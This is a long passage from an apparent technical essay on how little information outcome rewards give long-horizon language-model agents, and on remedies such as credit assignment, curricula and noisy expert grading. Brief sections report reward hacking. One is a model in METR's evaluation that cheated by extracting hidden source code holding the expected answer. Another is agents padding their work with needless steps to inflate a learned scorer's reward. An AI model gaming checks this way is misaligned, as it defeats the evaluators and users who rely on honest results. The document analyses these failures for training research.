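| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Larger groups help but require more attempts. Bay and Yearick calculate how large a group must be for its average update to reach 95% of the strength that an unlimited group would give. The group needs 11 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. Their approximate formula gives about 250 at 1%, but it underestimates the number needed for tasks this hard.

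These losses are common in practice. Bay and Yearick used measured success rates for about 215,000 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that the share reached 85% at the worst point of one training run.

The average pass rate can hide how many groups produce no update because all their results are identical. If half of a set of tasks are impossible for the model and it solves the other half 50% of the time, the average is 25%. In groups of four, 56% of groups would then have identical results, compared with 32% if the model had a 25% chance on every task. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found a large effect of this kind when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics in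 groups of four. Based on the starting accuracy of about 25%, 32% of groups would be expected to produce no update. In the run they logged, 69% of groups produced none, and in 55% of groups every attempt failed.

A group of failures does contain some information. At a pass rate of 10%, eight failures in a row provide 1.2 bits, which GRPO discards because it only compares attempts with one another. Nie and colleagues tried a simple alternative that gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, whatever happened in the rest of the group. When all attempts fail, the update makes each of them less probable, and they prove that on average this raises the chance that at least one attempt in a later group succeeds. They compared it with a close variant of GRPO over 200 training steps:

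| Group size | GRPO variant | Fixed +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

The untrained model scored 25.5%, so the GRPO variant learned almost nothing in the time available with groups of four. Doubling the group size mostly fixed this. The alternative was less consistent, with final scores between 65% and 90% over seven runs with groups of four. The problems were short and the model could already sometimes solve them, so the method may do worse on long projects.

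Fixed advantages also work with a single attempt, which GRPO cannot use. For the research agent, however, nine in ten updates would make everything it did over two weeks less likely, including what it did well, without providing any information about what to do instead.

Another common remedy is to sample again until a group has mixed results. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method called DAPO, which detects groups with identical rewards and resamples them. At a pass rate of 1%, finding a mixed group takes about 13 groups of eight on average, or just over 100 attempts. That many attempts is practical for a coding exercise but not for the research agent.

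*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a worse model would fail more problems anyway.

### Information per unit of compute

A low limit per attempt would matter less if attempts were cheap, but long attempts use a lot of compute. Patel separates the two problems with a simple identity:

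bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the usual unit for measuring training compute. Longer attempts give fewer samples per FLOP, and pass rates far from 50% give fewer bits per sample.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates the effect of length. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model could gain at most that much from each token of pretraining. The figure falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to around 3 for most of pretraining, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. As a check, Ord assumes GPT-4 has about a trillion weights, or 30 trillion bits of storage, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That comes to 3 bits of storage per token,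 though storage does not show how much the model learned.

In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the model must generate a whole attempt to get at most one bit of information. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, and a later version used about 23,000, so Ord puts the yield at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses that OpenAI's o3 model generated a million tokens per attempt. Dividing 3 bits per token by these yields gives a ratio of at least 30,000 for the mathematics problems and 3 million for the software tasks. In his own summary, Ord gives a more cautious range of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

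Ord's figures assume a pass rate of 50%, where a result is most informative. At 10%, a result gives about half as much information per token. Ord notes that high pass rates could also be a problem, because many practical uses need an agent that succeeds more than 99% of the time, and training it to that level means collecting results that are almost always successes.

Patel focuses on pass rates and illustrates their effect with a single token. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a 1-in-100,000 chance of choosing "blue" to follow "The sky is". In pretraining, the training program gives the model the right token, which provides 16.6 bits. If the program only marked the model's guess as right or wrong, the result would provide an average of 0.00018 bits, about 92,000 times less. The updates would also be erratic, because nearly every batch of guesses would contain no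 success, and a single success in a rare batch would have a large effect.

Patel adds that models spend most of their training at very low pass rates. He assumes that each tenfold rise in pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, so going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take four times as much as going from 1 in 10 to near certainty. This assumption is doubtful because the scaling laws he relies on describe a model's loss, not its pass rate. Going from 90% to 99% may also take as much compute as all the progress before it, and if progress were measured by error rate, very little of training would be spent at low pass rates. His conclusion is more likely to hold for tasks on which an agent starts with almost no chance of success.

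A low yield would not by itself make reinforcement learning's returns diminish faster than pretraining's, even if every improvement took 10,000 times more compute. The returns would diminish faster if attempts became longer during training, which does happen. R1-Zero's attempts grew from around 500 tokens to around 9,000, so a result late in training took about 18 times as many tokens as one near the start.

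### Whether the comparison is fair

Patel's formula for pretraining measures the surprise of one particular answer, while his formula for reinforcement learning averages over success and failure. This mismatch makes reinforcement learning look more informative than pretraining at pass rates above 50%. That cannot be right, because anyone who knows the correct answer can tell whether a guess was correct.

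A fair comparison averages both, and the result depends on the number of possible answers. With only two, learning that a guess was wrong also reveals the right answer, so the two methods provide the same information. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, revealing the right one provides 1.49 bits on average, while marking a guess drawn from those probabilities right or wrong provides 0.91. The gap becomes enormous only with very many possible answers, as in Patel's example of the untrained model.

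Long tasks complicate the calculation further because they usually have many acceptable answers. Suppose a tenth of the reports the research agent might write would satisfy the judges, and a colleague shows it one of them. The example may run to 10,000 tokens, but most of them reflect choices the judges don't care about. In a simple model where every acceptable report is equally likely to be the example, it provides log₂(1/p) bits about what the judges accept. At a pass rate of 10%, that is 3.3 bits, or seven times as much as an average verdict. At 0.1%, it is almost 900 times as much. These ratios are much smaller than Ord's upper figures because he counts every bit in a text, including those irrelevant to the task. An example can also teach the agent more than this model allows, such as a method it would never have tried.

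Ord acknowledges part of this. He calls his figures upper limits on what a model could learn, and says that much of the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worth little. He also accepts that a graded score could provide more than one bit, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, took the objection further in July 2026. He had found the information argument convincing but hard to reconcile with how quickly reinforcement learning works on language models. Training can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes produces strong gains after ten. He suggests, in an explanation he labels speculative, that almost all the information in pretraining concerns how to predict text, and only a little of it helps with any given task.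 The rest is noise for that task. Because the reward concerns only the task, a few bits of it can outweigh this noise if the base model is already close to success.

The argument is a good reason not to predict performance by counting bits, but the speed is less impressive when measured in attempts. R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts per step, so ten steps of that size would take 5,120 attempts, which the research agent would need about 205 years to make. Gains in ten steps show that each update can be very effective, but they don't show how much a model can learn from each attempt.

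Millidge also notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts tends to work less well than policy-gradient training, although imitation gives it a target for every token. He concludes that the difference lies in the objective. But if a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the basic policy gradient only raises the probability of successful attempts, just as imitation does. If policy-gradient training does better, the likely reasons are that it subtracts the average reward, so failed attempts become less likely, and that it keeps collecting new attempts as the model changes. In that case, the comparison would be weak evidence about how relevant the bits are to the task.

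Ord and Millidge agree more than their headline claims suggest. Ord attributes the success of reinforcement learning to its teaching narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining covers thousands of subjects at once. Millidge expects large gains on the rewarded tasks and little improvement elsewhere, for much the same reason. A few relevant bits may be enough for a single well-defined task, but having so few is more of a concern if the goal is an agent that gets better at its job in general.

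### How little of the model has to change

If a training run provides little information, it should be possible to store what the model learned in a small number of weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at that AI company, tests this prediction. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each of the model's weight matrices W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, multiplied by a constant γ:

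W′ = W + γBA

The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Schulman's argument that small adapters should suffice resembles the entropy bound. A policy-gradient update is the change in weights that would make the attempt more probable, multiplied by the advantage, a single number. That change depends on the model and the attempt but not on the reward, so all the information about what earns a reward must come through the advantage. Multiplying the advantage by a vector of billions of numbers adds no information about the reward, because no calculation can add information about the source of its data (the data-processing inequality). If the advantage can take B different values, the update contains at most log₂ B bits about the reward.

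The argument applies to policy gradients, not to reinforcement learning in general, as Thinking Machines notes. An algorithm that learned to predict what the agent observes could learn much more from each attempt. The argument also assumes that the record of an attempt contains no hint of what earns a reward. That assumption is reasonable when a model solves a mathematics problem without outside help, but a two-week project produces failed commands and test results that do contain hints.

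Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. The results contained at most 320,000 bits, or one per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million weights, and earlier research suggests that a neural network can store about 2 bits per weight, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. That would be enough even for the 5.3 million results from R1-Zero's training. As predicted, training the adapter reached the same peak performance as training all the weights, as far as such noisy training can show. In supervised learning on large datasets, small adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. This contrast supports the bound better than the reinforcement learning result alone.

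Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the adapter far smaller. Their method fixes a set of random directions in which the weights can move and trains only how far they move in each, with many layers sharing the same few numbers. Using GRPO, they trained 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when they trained every weight. The adapter can hold only 208 bits, so the improvement required at most 208 bits of information, given the original model and the fixed directions.

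With only 13 trainable parameters, the model scored 91% on the grade-school problems after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised training on worked solutions. Morris and colleagues offer an explanation close to Millidge's. Repeated attempts at the same problem separate what affects the reward from what does not, but a single worked solution doesn't show which parts matter, so the model has to learn them all.

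Their results may depend heavily on the particular models. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for similar performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiments also cover only mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. If so, 208 bits was enough to bring out an existing ability. Learning facts that no model has seen, such as which of the company's datasets contain errors, would take more bits, and success-or-failure results supply them very slowly.

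### Why a low starting pass rate starves the method

Despite their disagreements, Patel, Millidge and Schulman all expect outcome rewards to fail when an agent almost never succeeds. Under Schulman's bound, an initial model that never earns a reward learns nothing, because the advantage is always the same and its entropy is therefore zero. Millidge accepts that this is why reinforcement learning could not teach a language from scratch, and why it works on language models only after pretraining. He adds that developers now often train a model on examples of agent-like behaviour before reinforcement learning, partly so that some of its attempts will succeed. Patel regards pretraining and longer reasoning during an attempt as ways of raising the pass rate.

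Information per attempt increases most when a very low pass rate is raised. Going from 0.1% to 10% increases it about 41 times, while going from 10% to 50% about doubles it. A developer whose agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts should therefore look for easier versions of the task, better examples or a stronger base model before running more attempts. Curricula, which start with easier tasks, and rewards for individual steps also increase the information per attempt.

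At its current pass rate of 10%, the research agent's verdicts provide 11.7 bits a year. At 1% they would provide about 2 bits, enough to choose between four hypotheses. If the company gave the agent easier projects and it succeeded half the time, the verdicts would provide at most 25 bits, roughly what Ord estimates a model gets from eight tokens of pretraining text. The agent will therefore have to learn mostly from the record of its work.

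## Working out which steps caused the result

Suppose one of the research agent's projects has ten steps. The agent chooses a question, reads earlier work, and in step three divides its data into a training set and a test set, but puts some examples in both. It spends the remaining seven steps training models, analysing the results and writing a careful report. The results look excellent because the models were trained on part of the test set. The senior researchers cannot reproduce them, and they judge the project a failure.

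An outcome reward scores all ten steps alike, so training on the failed attempt makes the careful reading and the clear report less likely along with the faulty split. When an attempt succeeds, training makes its unhelpful steps more likely too. *SWE-MILE* (2026) notes that, for software agents, a reward for the final result makes it hard to identify the redundant steps in a successful attempt.

Over many attempts these mistakes mostly cancel out, because careful reading also occurs in successful projects while a faulty split does not, but twenty-five projects are too few for that. Suppose each of a project's ten steps is a choice between two options, only the choice at step three matters, and three projects succeed in a year. All three must have made the right choice at step three. But each of the other nine choices has a one-in-four chance of being the same in all three projects, so on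 average about two of them will look as important as step three.

### Predicting the result from the middle

A value function predicts the final result from a point partway through an attempt. If V(s) is the expected final reward when the agent continues from situation s, the credit for step t is the change in the prediction:

credit(t) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

After the last step, the actual result R replaces the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance of success starts at 50%, rises to 60% after two good steps, falls to 10% after the faulty split and drifts to zero by the end. Steps one and two get +0.05 each, step three gets −0.50, and the last seven steps share −0.10. The credits always add up to R − V(s₀), here −0.50, so a bad value function assigns credit to the wrong steps but cannot change the total.

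A value function is usually a second neural network trained on finished attempts, but DeepSeek decided against using one for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the second network is usually about as large as the model itself, and that its task is nearly impossible when the model reasons at length, because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier.

DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO, an older method that uses a value network, on mathematics problems. Raising PPO's λ setting makes it rely less on the network's midpoint predictions and more on the actual result. At the common value of 0.95, the final reward has a direct weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 tokens before the end, and PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At λ = 1, the final reward has full weight for every token, and PPO did nearly as well as GRPO.

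If a task can be replayed, the developer can estimate the chance of success after each step without a value network, by saving the state, letting the agent continue from there several times, and counting the successes. Ten or twenty continuations from each point would usually reveal a drop from 60% to 10%. Smaller changes require many more. If the chance of success is near 50%, a five-point change needs about 800 continuations from each point before it exceeds two standard errors. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls such estimates unreliable on simple agent tasks and infeasible on long, complex ones. For the research agent, a single continuation from step three would take more than a week.

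Intermediate steps are easier to evaluate in mathematics, where a final answer can be checked automatically. In *Learning to Think*, Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) cut off two small models' reasoning at up to 30 points and asked for a final answer each time. Accuracy peaked after about 16 to 20 segments and then declined, so the later segments made the answers worse on average. They then trained models with a reward for each segment, based on an estimate of how much the segment had taught the model about the problem. This improved performance by about 3.7% over methods that use only the outcome, with roughly twice the token efficiency. A developer could also stop the research agent halfway and ask for a report, but a person would have to read the report to judge it.

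### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores individual steps. It may rate whether a step is correct or estimate how much progress the step made. A model that estimates progress is close to a value function. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, treats both approaches as forms of credit assignment. Training a process reward model requires labels for individual steps, which come from people, a stronger model, or repeated continuations from each step.

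DeepSeek tried process rewards early in the development of R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned scorer also invites reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing the work well, so DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining the scorer. DeepSeek also dropped a search method that explored many possible continuations, partly because the value model that guided the search was too hard to train.

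DeepSeek's difficulty with defining steps mostly disappears with agents. An agent's record already consists of turns, each with some reasoning, an action and a response from the environment, and *Self-Credit* (2026) formalises long tasks this way. Judging the steps has also become easier where the developer knows the answer in advance. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, planted bugs in 77 code repositories, which gave them about 60,000 usable problems with known repairs. A stronger model then solved these problems under supervision:

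1. At each step, the model proposed several actions of different kinds, such as inspecting a file, editing code or running tests.
2. A checking program tried the actions in separate copies of the environment.
3. It scored each action by whether more tests passed, whether the agent had moved closer to the faulty code, whether an edit resembled the known repair, and whether the action revealed useful information. It deducted points for long or repetitive actions.
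4. The best action became part of a training example, and the rejected ones became examples of mistakes for a process reward model.

Han and colleagues used that model's scores as extra rewards in reinforcement learning and later to discard weak actions while the agent worked. They report large gains for models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Because they changed the training examples, the rewards and the search together, the overall gain doesn't show how much the step scores contributed.

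Other recent results favour finer credit, though on easier tasks. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt, which is coarse, with credit for single steps, which is noisy. The mix depends on how low a probability the model assigned to its own response at that step. This method had the highest average success rate of the methods compared in a simulated household and a simulated web shop. *DeepSearch* (2025) successfully used tree search to train a small mathematics model and concludes that fine-grained credit was essential. These models had at most 7 billion weights, and the best reward design may change with size. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which small models benefited from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler dense rewards.

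DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking remains valid. If a scorer gives 0.1 points for every sensible-looking step, 20 unnecessary file checks earn two points, twice the reward for finishing the task. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a developer can avoid this by rewarding changes in a score that depends only on the current situation. A useless check doesn't change the score, so it earns nothing. An agent that gets a high score halfway through by bluffing loses the gain when the real result arrives. This method protects the final objective even if the scores are poor, although poor scores can slow learning.

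DeepSeek's failure is therefore no longer strong evidence against step scores for agents in general. The better evidence comes from tasks where a program can check progress, such as those with planted bugs, hidden tests or simulated shops. A research agent's choice of question can't be checked this way because there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

### Subtasks that recur across projects

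Most of the agent's projects involve choosing datasets, splitting them, training models and comparing the results with a baseline. At 40 training runs per project, the agent would get 1,000 runs a year, and it can usually tell within hours whether a run worked. A program can find duplicates between a training set and a test set in seconds, so the agent could practise splitting data on thousands of old datasets without waiting for another project to fail.

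To use this, the developer needs to know where each subtask begins and ends and have a separate check for each one. Software tests partly meet these requirements. VeRPO, a method that SWE-MILE describes, turns the result of each test into a reward instead of giving a reward only when all of them pass. It also adjusts for test difficulty, because many easy tests could otherwise outweigh the one that matters.

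Checking each part of the work separately doesn't work when every part passes but the whole still fails. For example, a project may have a sound data split, a stable training run and a fair baseline, but address a question that the judges consider trivial. Combining the parts is also a separate skill, as an experiment with chained arithmetic problems shows.

### Lengthening the task gradually

A curriculum trains the agent on short versions of a task and lengthens them as the agent improves. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems from grade-school mathematics questions by putting the answer to one into the text of the next, and they rewarded only the last answer. For example, the amount someone earns from babysitting in the first question determines the price of a wallet in the second, and the answer to that determines the number of pages in a letter in the third.

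Before training, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of chains of two, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that longer chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values. They trained the model for 200 steps at each chain length from one to five, with 16 attempts per step, or about 16,000 attempts in total. For comparison, they used the same compute in three other ways. The table gives accuracy by chain length.

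| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths, mixed at random | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Only the curriculum helped much with longer chains. It also raised accuracy on chains of eight, which the model had never trained on, from zero to 2.2%. Even with 128 tries per long problem for each model, the curriculum model solved more than the untrained one. This suggests that it learned something new and did not just become more consistent.

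Motwani and colleagues also claim that a curriculum needs exponentially fewer attempts than training at full length. Their argument starts from the chance qⱼ that the model gets step j right if all earlier steps were right. The chance of completing h steps is

s_h = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_h

When the reward comes only at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to N × s_h, where N is the number of attempts in a batch and s_h is the chance of getting all h steps right. To keep updates equally reliable, N must therefore grow in proportion to 1/s_h. If the model has a 50% chance at each step, 1/s_h is 32 for five steps, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. In a curriculum, the model has nearly mastered the earlier steps by the time it trains on a new one, so most attempts reach the new step. The batch then needs to grow only in proportion to the length of the task. A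 separate reward for every correct step would have the same effect.

The proof makes strong assumptions:

- Each depth has its own weights, apart from one shared set for basic problem-solving, so practice on short chains cannot directly improve or damage the skills that longer chains require.
- The model masters each length before it moves on. To complete five steps half the time, it would need about an 87% chance at each one.
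- It does not forget what it learned at earlier lengths.
- Training on a step does not become drastically less effective as the model approaches mastery.

The experiment does not meet these conditions. A real model uses the same weights at every depth. Dividing each accuracy in the last row by the one before it gives success rates of about 52% to 68% for the second to fifth steps, well short of mastery. The curriculum still worked, so the assumptions are stricter than necessary.

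The theory also fails to explain one of the comparisons. It predicts that training on a random mix of the five lengths will be about five times slower, because only a fifth of the updates train the step the model is ready for. Instead, the mix reduced accuracy on pairs from 35.1% to 12.7%, and slow learning cannot explain a decline. Training on one length may have interfered with another, or the run may have been unstable. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that the order of tasks matters but weak evidence for the exponential claim.

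A curriculum for the research agent might start with reproducing a single figure from an old project, then repeating a whole project whose answer is on file, and then working on small new questions. A program could check much of the early work. But a long project also requires choosing a question, and the agent wouldn't practise that until the last stage because the tasks on file already come with one. At that stage, judging the work is slow again.

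### Whether length itself is the obstacle

A theoretical result appears to contradict the claim that longer tasks need exponentially more attempts. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, studied tabular problems, which are small enough to list every situation (state) and every action. They assumed that rewards are never negative and that the total for one attempt is at most 1, so longer attempts cannot earn more just by being longer. To come within ε of the best possible average reward with high probability, a learner then needs a number of attempts that is at most

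polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and log H

where H is the number of steps. Two researchers had conjectured in 2018 that the number must grow polynomially with H itself. Because only the logarithm matters, doubling a task from 1,000 steps to 2,000 increases log H by just a tenth. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) later removed even that dependence.

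The proof relies on reusing observations. Whenever the learner takes an action in some state, it records what happens next. It can later combine these records to simulate how a different strategy would have performed. In a long attempt, the learner visits the same states many times, so it collects many records.

A combination lock shows how this fits with the exponential argument. A lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, and if it gives no sign until it opens, each extra dial multiplies the work by ten. If every dial clicks when it is in the right position, each try can test one digit on all the dials at once, so nine tries are enough to work out the combination, however many dials there are. Motwani and colleagues analyse a method that can use only whether the lock opened, while Wang, Du and their co-authors analyse a learner that can use the clicks.

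The result does not carry over directly to language agents because they have far too many states. An agent's state includes everything it has read and done. With only two options at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million possible histories, and the number doubles with every further step. A bound that is polynomial in the number of states is therefore exponential in the length of the task. The agent also rarely returns to exactly the same state, so it has few records to reuse. Finally, the theorem requires the environment to be the same every time, whereas the research agent's projects differ.

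Despite the theorem, learning can take many attempts even in small problems. In the worst case, any method needs a number of attempts proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, divided by ε². For 100 states, ten actions and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 100,000. This figure assumes a learner that starts with no knowledge. A language model starts with a great deal, so it could need far fewer attempts, but the theorem can't be used to estimate how many.

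*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves a related theorem about feedback, that learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from scored steps, up to polynomial factors in the length of the task, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. An agent that almost never succeeds has no such data. A polynomial factor can also be enormous in practice, since the square of 2,000 steps is four million. These theorems suggest that length makes learning harder mainly when the intermediate steps give no usable sign of whether they went well.

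### Having the agent review its own record

The remaining remedy is to let the agent read the record of its attempt once it knows the result, and mark the steps that helped or hurt. In the failed project, the agent would know that the senior researchers could not reproduce the results, and it would know from its general training that overlap between training and test data is a common cause of this. It could then go back to step three and find the duplicates. One attempt might be enough, because the agent would use an explanation of the failure and not just the correlation between its choices and the failure.

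*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) builds a training method on a similar idea. The underlying mathematics is Bayes' rule:

P(action | situation, success) / P(action | situation) = P(success | situation, action) / P(success | situation)

Suppose in a given situation the agent checks its data for duplicates in 20% of all attempts, but in 40% of the attempts that succeed. The left side is then 2, so attempts with the check succeed twice as often as attempts overall. Measuring these frequencies would take many attempts, so the method has the language model estimate them in hindsight, without a separate value network. This takes little compute, but any error in the model's estimates becomes an error in the credit.

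That is a serious weakness because a fluent explanation can be wrong. The agent that overlooked the duplicates may overlook them again, or it may blame a harmless choice that looks unusual. The developer can reduce the risk by having the reviewer propose a test. To check the explanation about step three, the agent can remove the duplicates, retrain one model and see whether the excellent result disappears. This might take a day and wouldn't need a verdict from the senior researchers. Such tests work only for steps the agent can repeat separately from the rest of the project.

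Another, more basic objection is that judgments of intermediate steps are themselves hard to verify, so it is unclear how anyone could train a reviewer to make them well. Developers want these judgments because the final result contains so little information. Rewarding the reviewer for agreeing with the verdicts would give it 25 labels a year. Rewarding it when its advice improves later projects would be even slower, since the company would first have to find out whether those projects had improved.

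Hard-to-verify tasks share many of their steps with tasks that a program can check, so a reviewer can learn to recognise a faulty data split, a misread error message or an unsupported conclusion in work where the truth is known. A developer could even create any number of failures with a known cause, much as Han and colleagues planted bugs in software. The developer would take a successful project, introduce a mistake at a random step, let the work continue to the end, and reward the reviewer for finding that step.

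The strength of this reply depends on whether the skill transfers. The model that Motwani and colleagues trained on chained arithmetic improved from 22.9% to 47.1% on propositional logic and from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME problems, but its accuracy on geometry fell from 3.7% to 2.6%. These results are encouraging but uneven, and they measure how well the model solves problems, not how well it judges the steps of someone else's solution. Planted mistakes may also be easier to find than the ones agents make on their own.

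Transfer is least likely to help with steps that have no counterpart in checkable tasks. A reviewer trained on planted mistakes could probably learn to catch the duplicates in step three. But it would still have to rely almost entirely on the senior researchers' verdicts to judge whether the question in step one was worth two weeks.

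## Getting feedback when nobody can say whether the attempt succeeded

Senior researchers can disagree about whether a question was worth two weeks of work, and no later event is certain to settle it. A company without a trustworthy result can instead ask experts for grades and advice, have a model score the work against a checklist, compare attempts with one another, record how users react, or look for early signs of a result that will arrive late. All of these provide some information about the quality of the work, but they also contain errors that an agent can learn to exploit in training.

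### The same work, different verdicts

Deciding what counts as success can be difficult even when a program does the checking. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

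| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its usual rule makes sense because someone who wants working software has no use for a stolen answer. But a company that trained an agent on the raw test results would be applying the last rule and rewarding the cheating.

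Research has no test suite. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers, giving one 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject"). The agents had done all the engineering themselves, but they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and wrote up weak negative results.

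Model reviewers gave more lenient reviews. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but its verdict was usually only "weak reject". One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

The experts might have been biased, since they had already answered the questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, the model reviewers raised many of the same objections, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. The study's coauthors disagree about why the attempts failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or premature commitment to one idea. This disagreement matters more for learning than the grade does, because each diagnosis calls for a different change to the agent.

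### Grades and advice from experts

Expert grading is slow. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days of work by people who knew the exact question. At two days per review, reviewing the research agent's 25 projects a year would take 50 working days.

Ordinary conference reviewing takes each reviewer only a few hours, but its decisions are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. If each paper has a correct decision and the committees make errors independently and at the same rate, 25% disagreement implies that each is wrong about 15% of the time. Committees that share prejudices would be wrong more often than that.

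Experts' comments are often more useful than their grades. One of the original authors objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. An agent can apply that lesson to its next project, whereas a score of 1 out of 6 tells it only that the paper was bad. (How to turn such comments into a change in the agent is a separate problem.)

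Experts also help by ranking problems by severity. The model reviewers listed the most serious flaws alongside many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the research. But an expert's advice can mislead. A researcher who spent months on one method may see any other method as a mistake, and an agent that gets all its advice from that person will inherit the preference.

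### What a wrong verdict costs

The information in a noisy verdict is the uncertainty about the verdict minus the part that comes from the judge's own errors. Suppose an attempt has an even chance of success and the judge errs with probability e, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. The verdict then provides

1 − H(e) bits

about the true result, where H is the entropy function from the calculation of what a correct result can teach. A judge who errs 10% of the time leaves 0.53 bits of the original 1, and one who errs 20% of the time leaves 0.28. The loss is so large because nobody knows which verdicts are wrong.

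Wrong verdicts do more damage when successes are rare. The table compares an agent whose true success rate is 50% with one whose true rate is 10%.

| Judge's error rate | Bits per verdict, 50% true success | Bits per verdict, 10% true success | Approved attempts that truly succeeded, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.47 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.21 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.10 | 31% |

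With a 10% error rate, half of the approved projects are failures, because failures outnumber successes nine to one. A year of 25 verdicts would provide at most 5.3 bits about the true results, compared with 11.7 if every verdict were correct.

The senior researchers approve 10% of the research agent's projects. If they wrongly approve one in ten failed projects, they would approve 10% even if every project failed. The company should therefore find out how often the researchers approve bad work before it trains on their approvals. It could add a few reports with known, well-hidden faults to the ones they review, without telling them.

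Using more judges helps if their errors are independent. If three judges each err 20% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong 10.4% of the time. However, this triples the amount of reading, and it doesn't correct errors that all three judges share.

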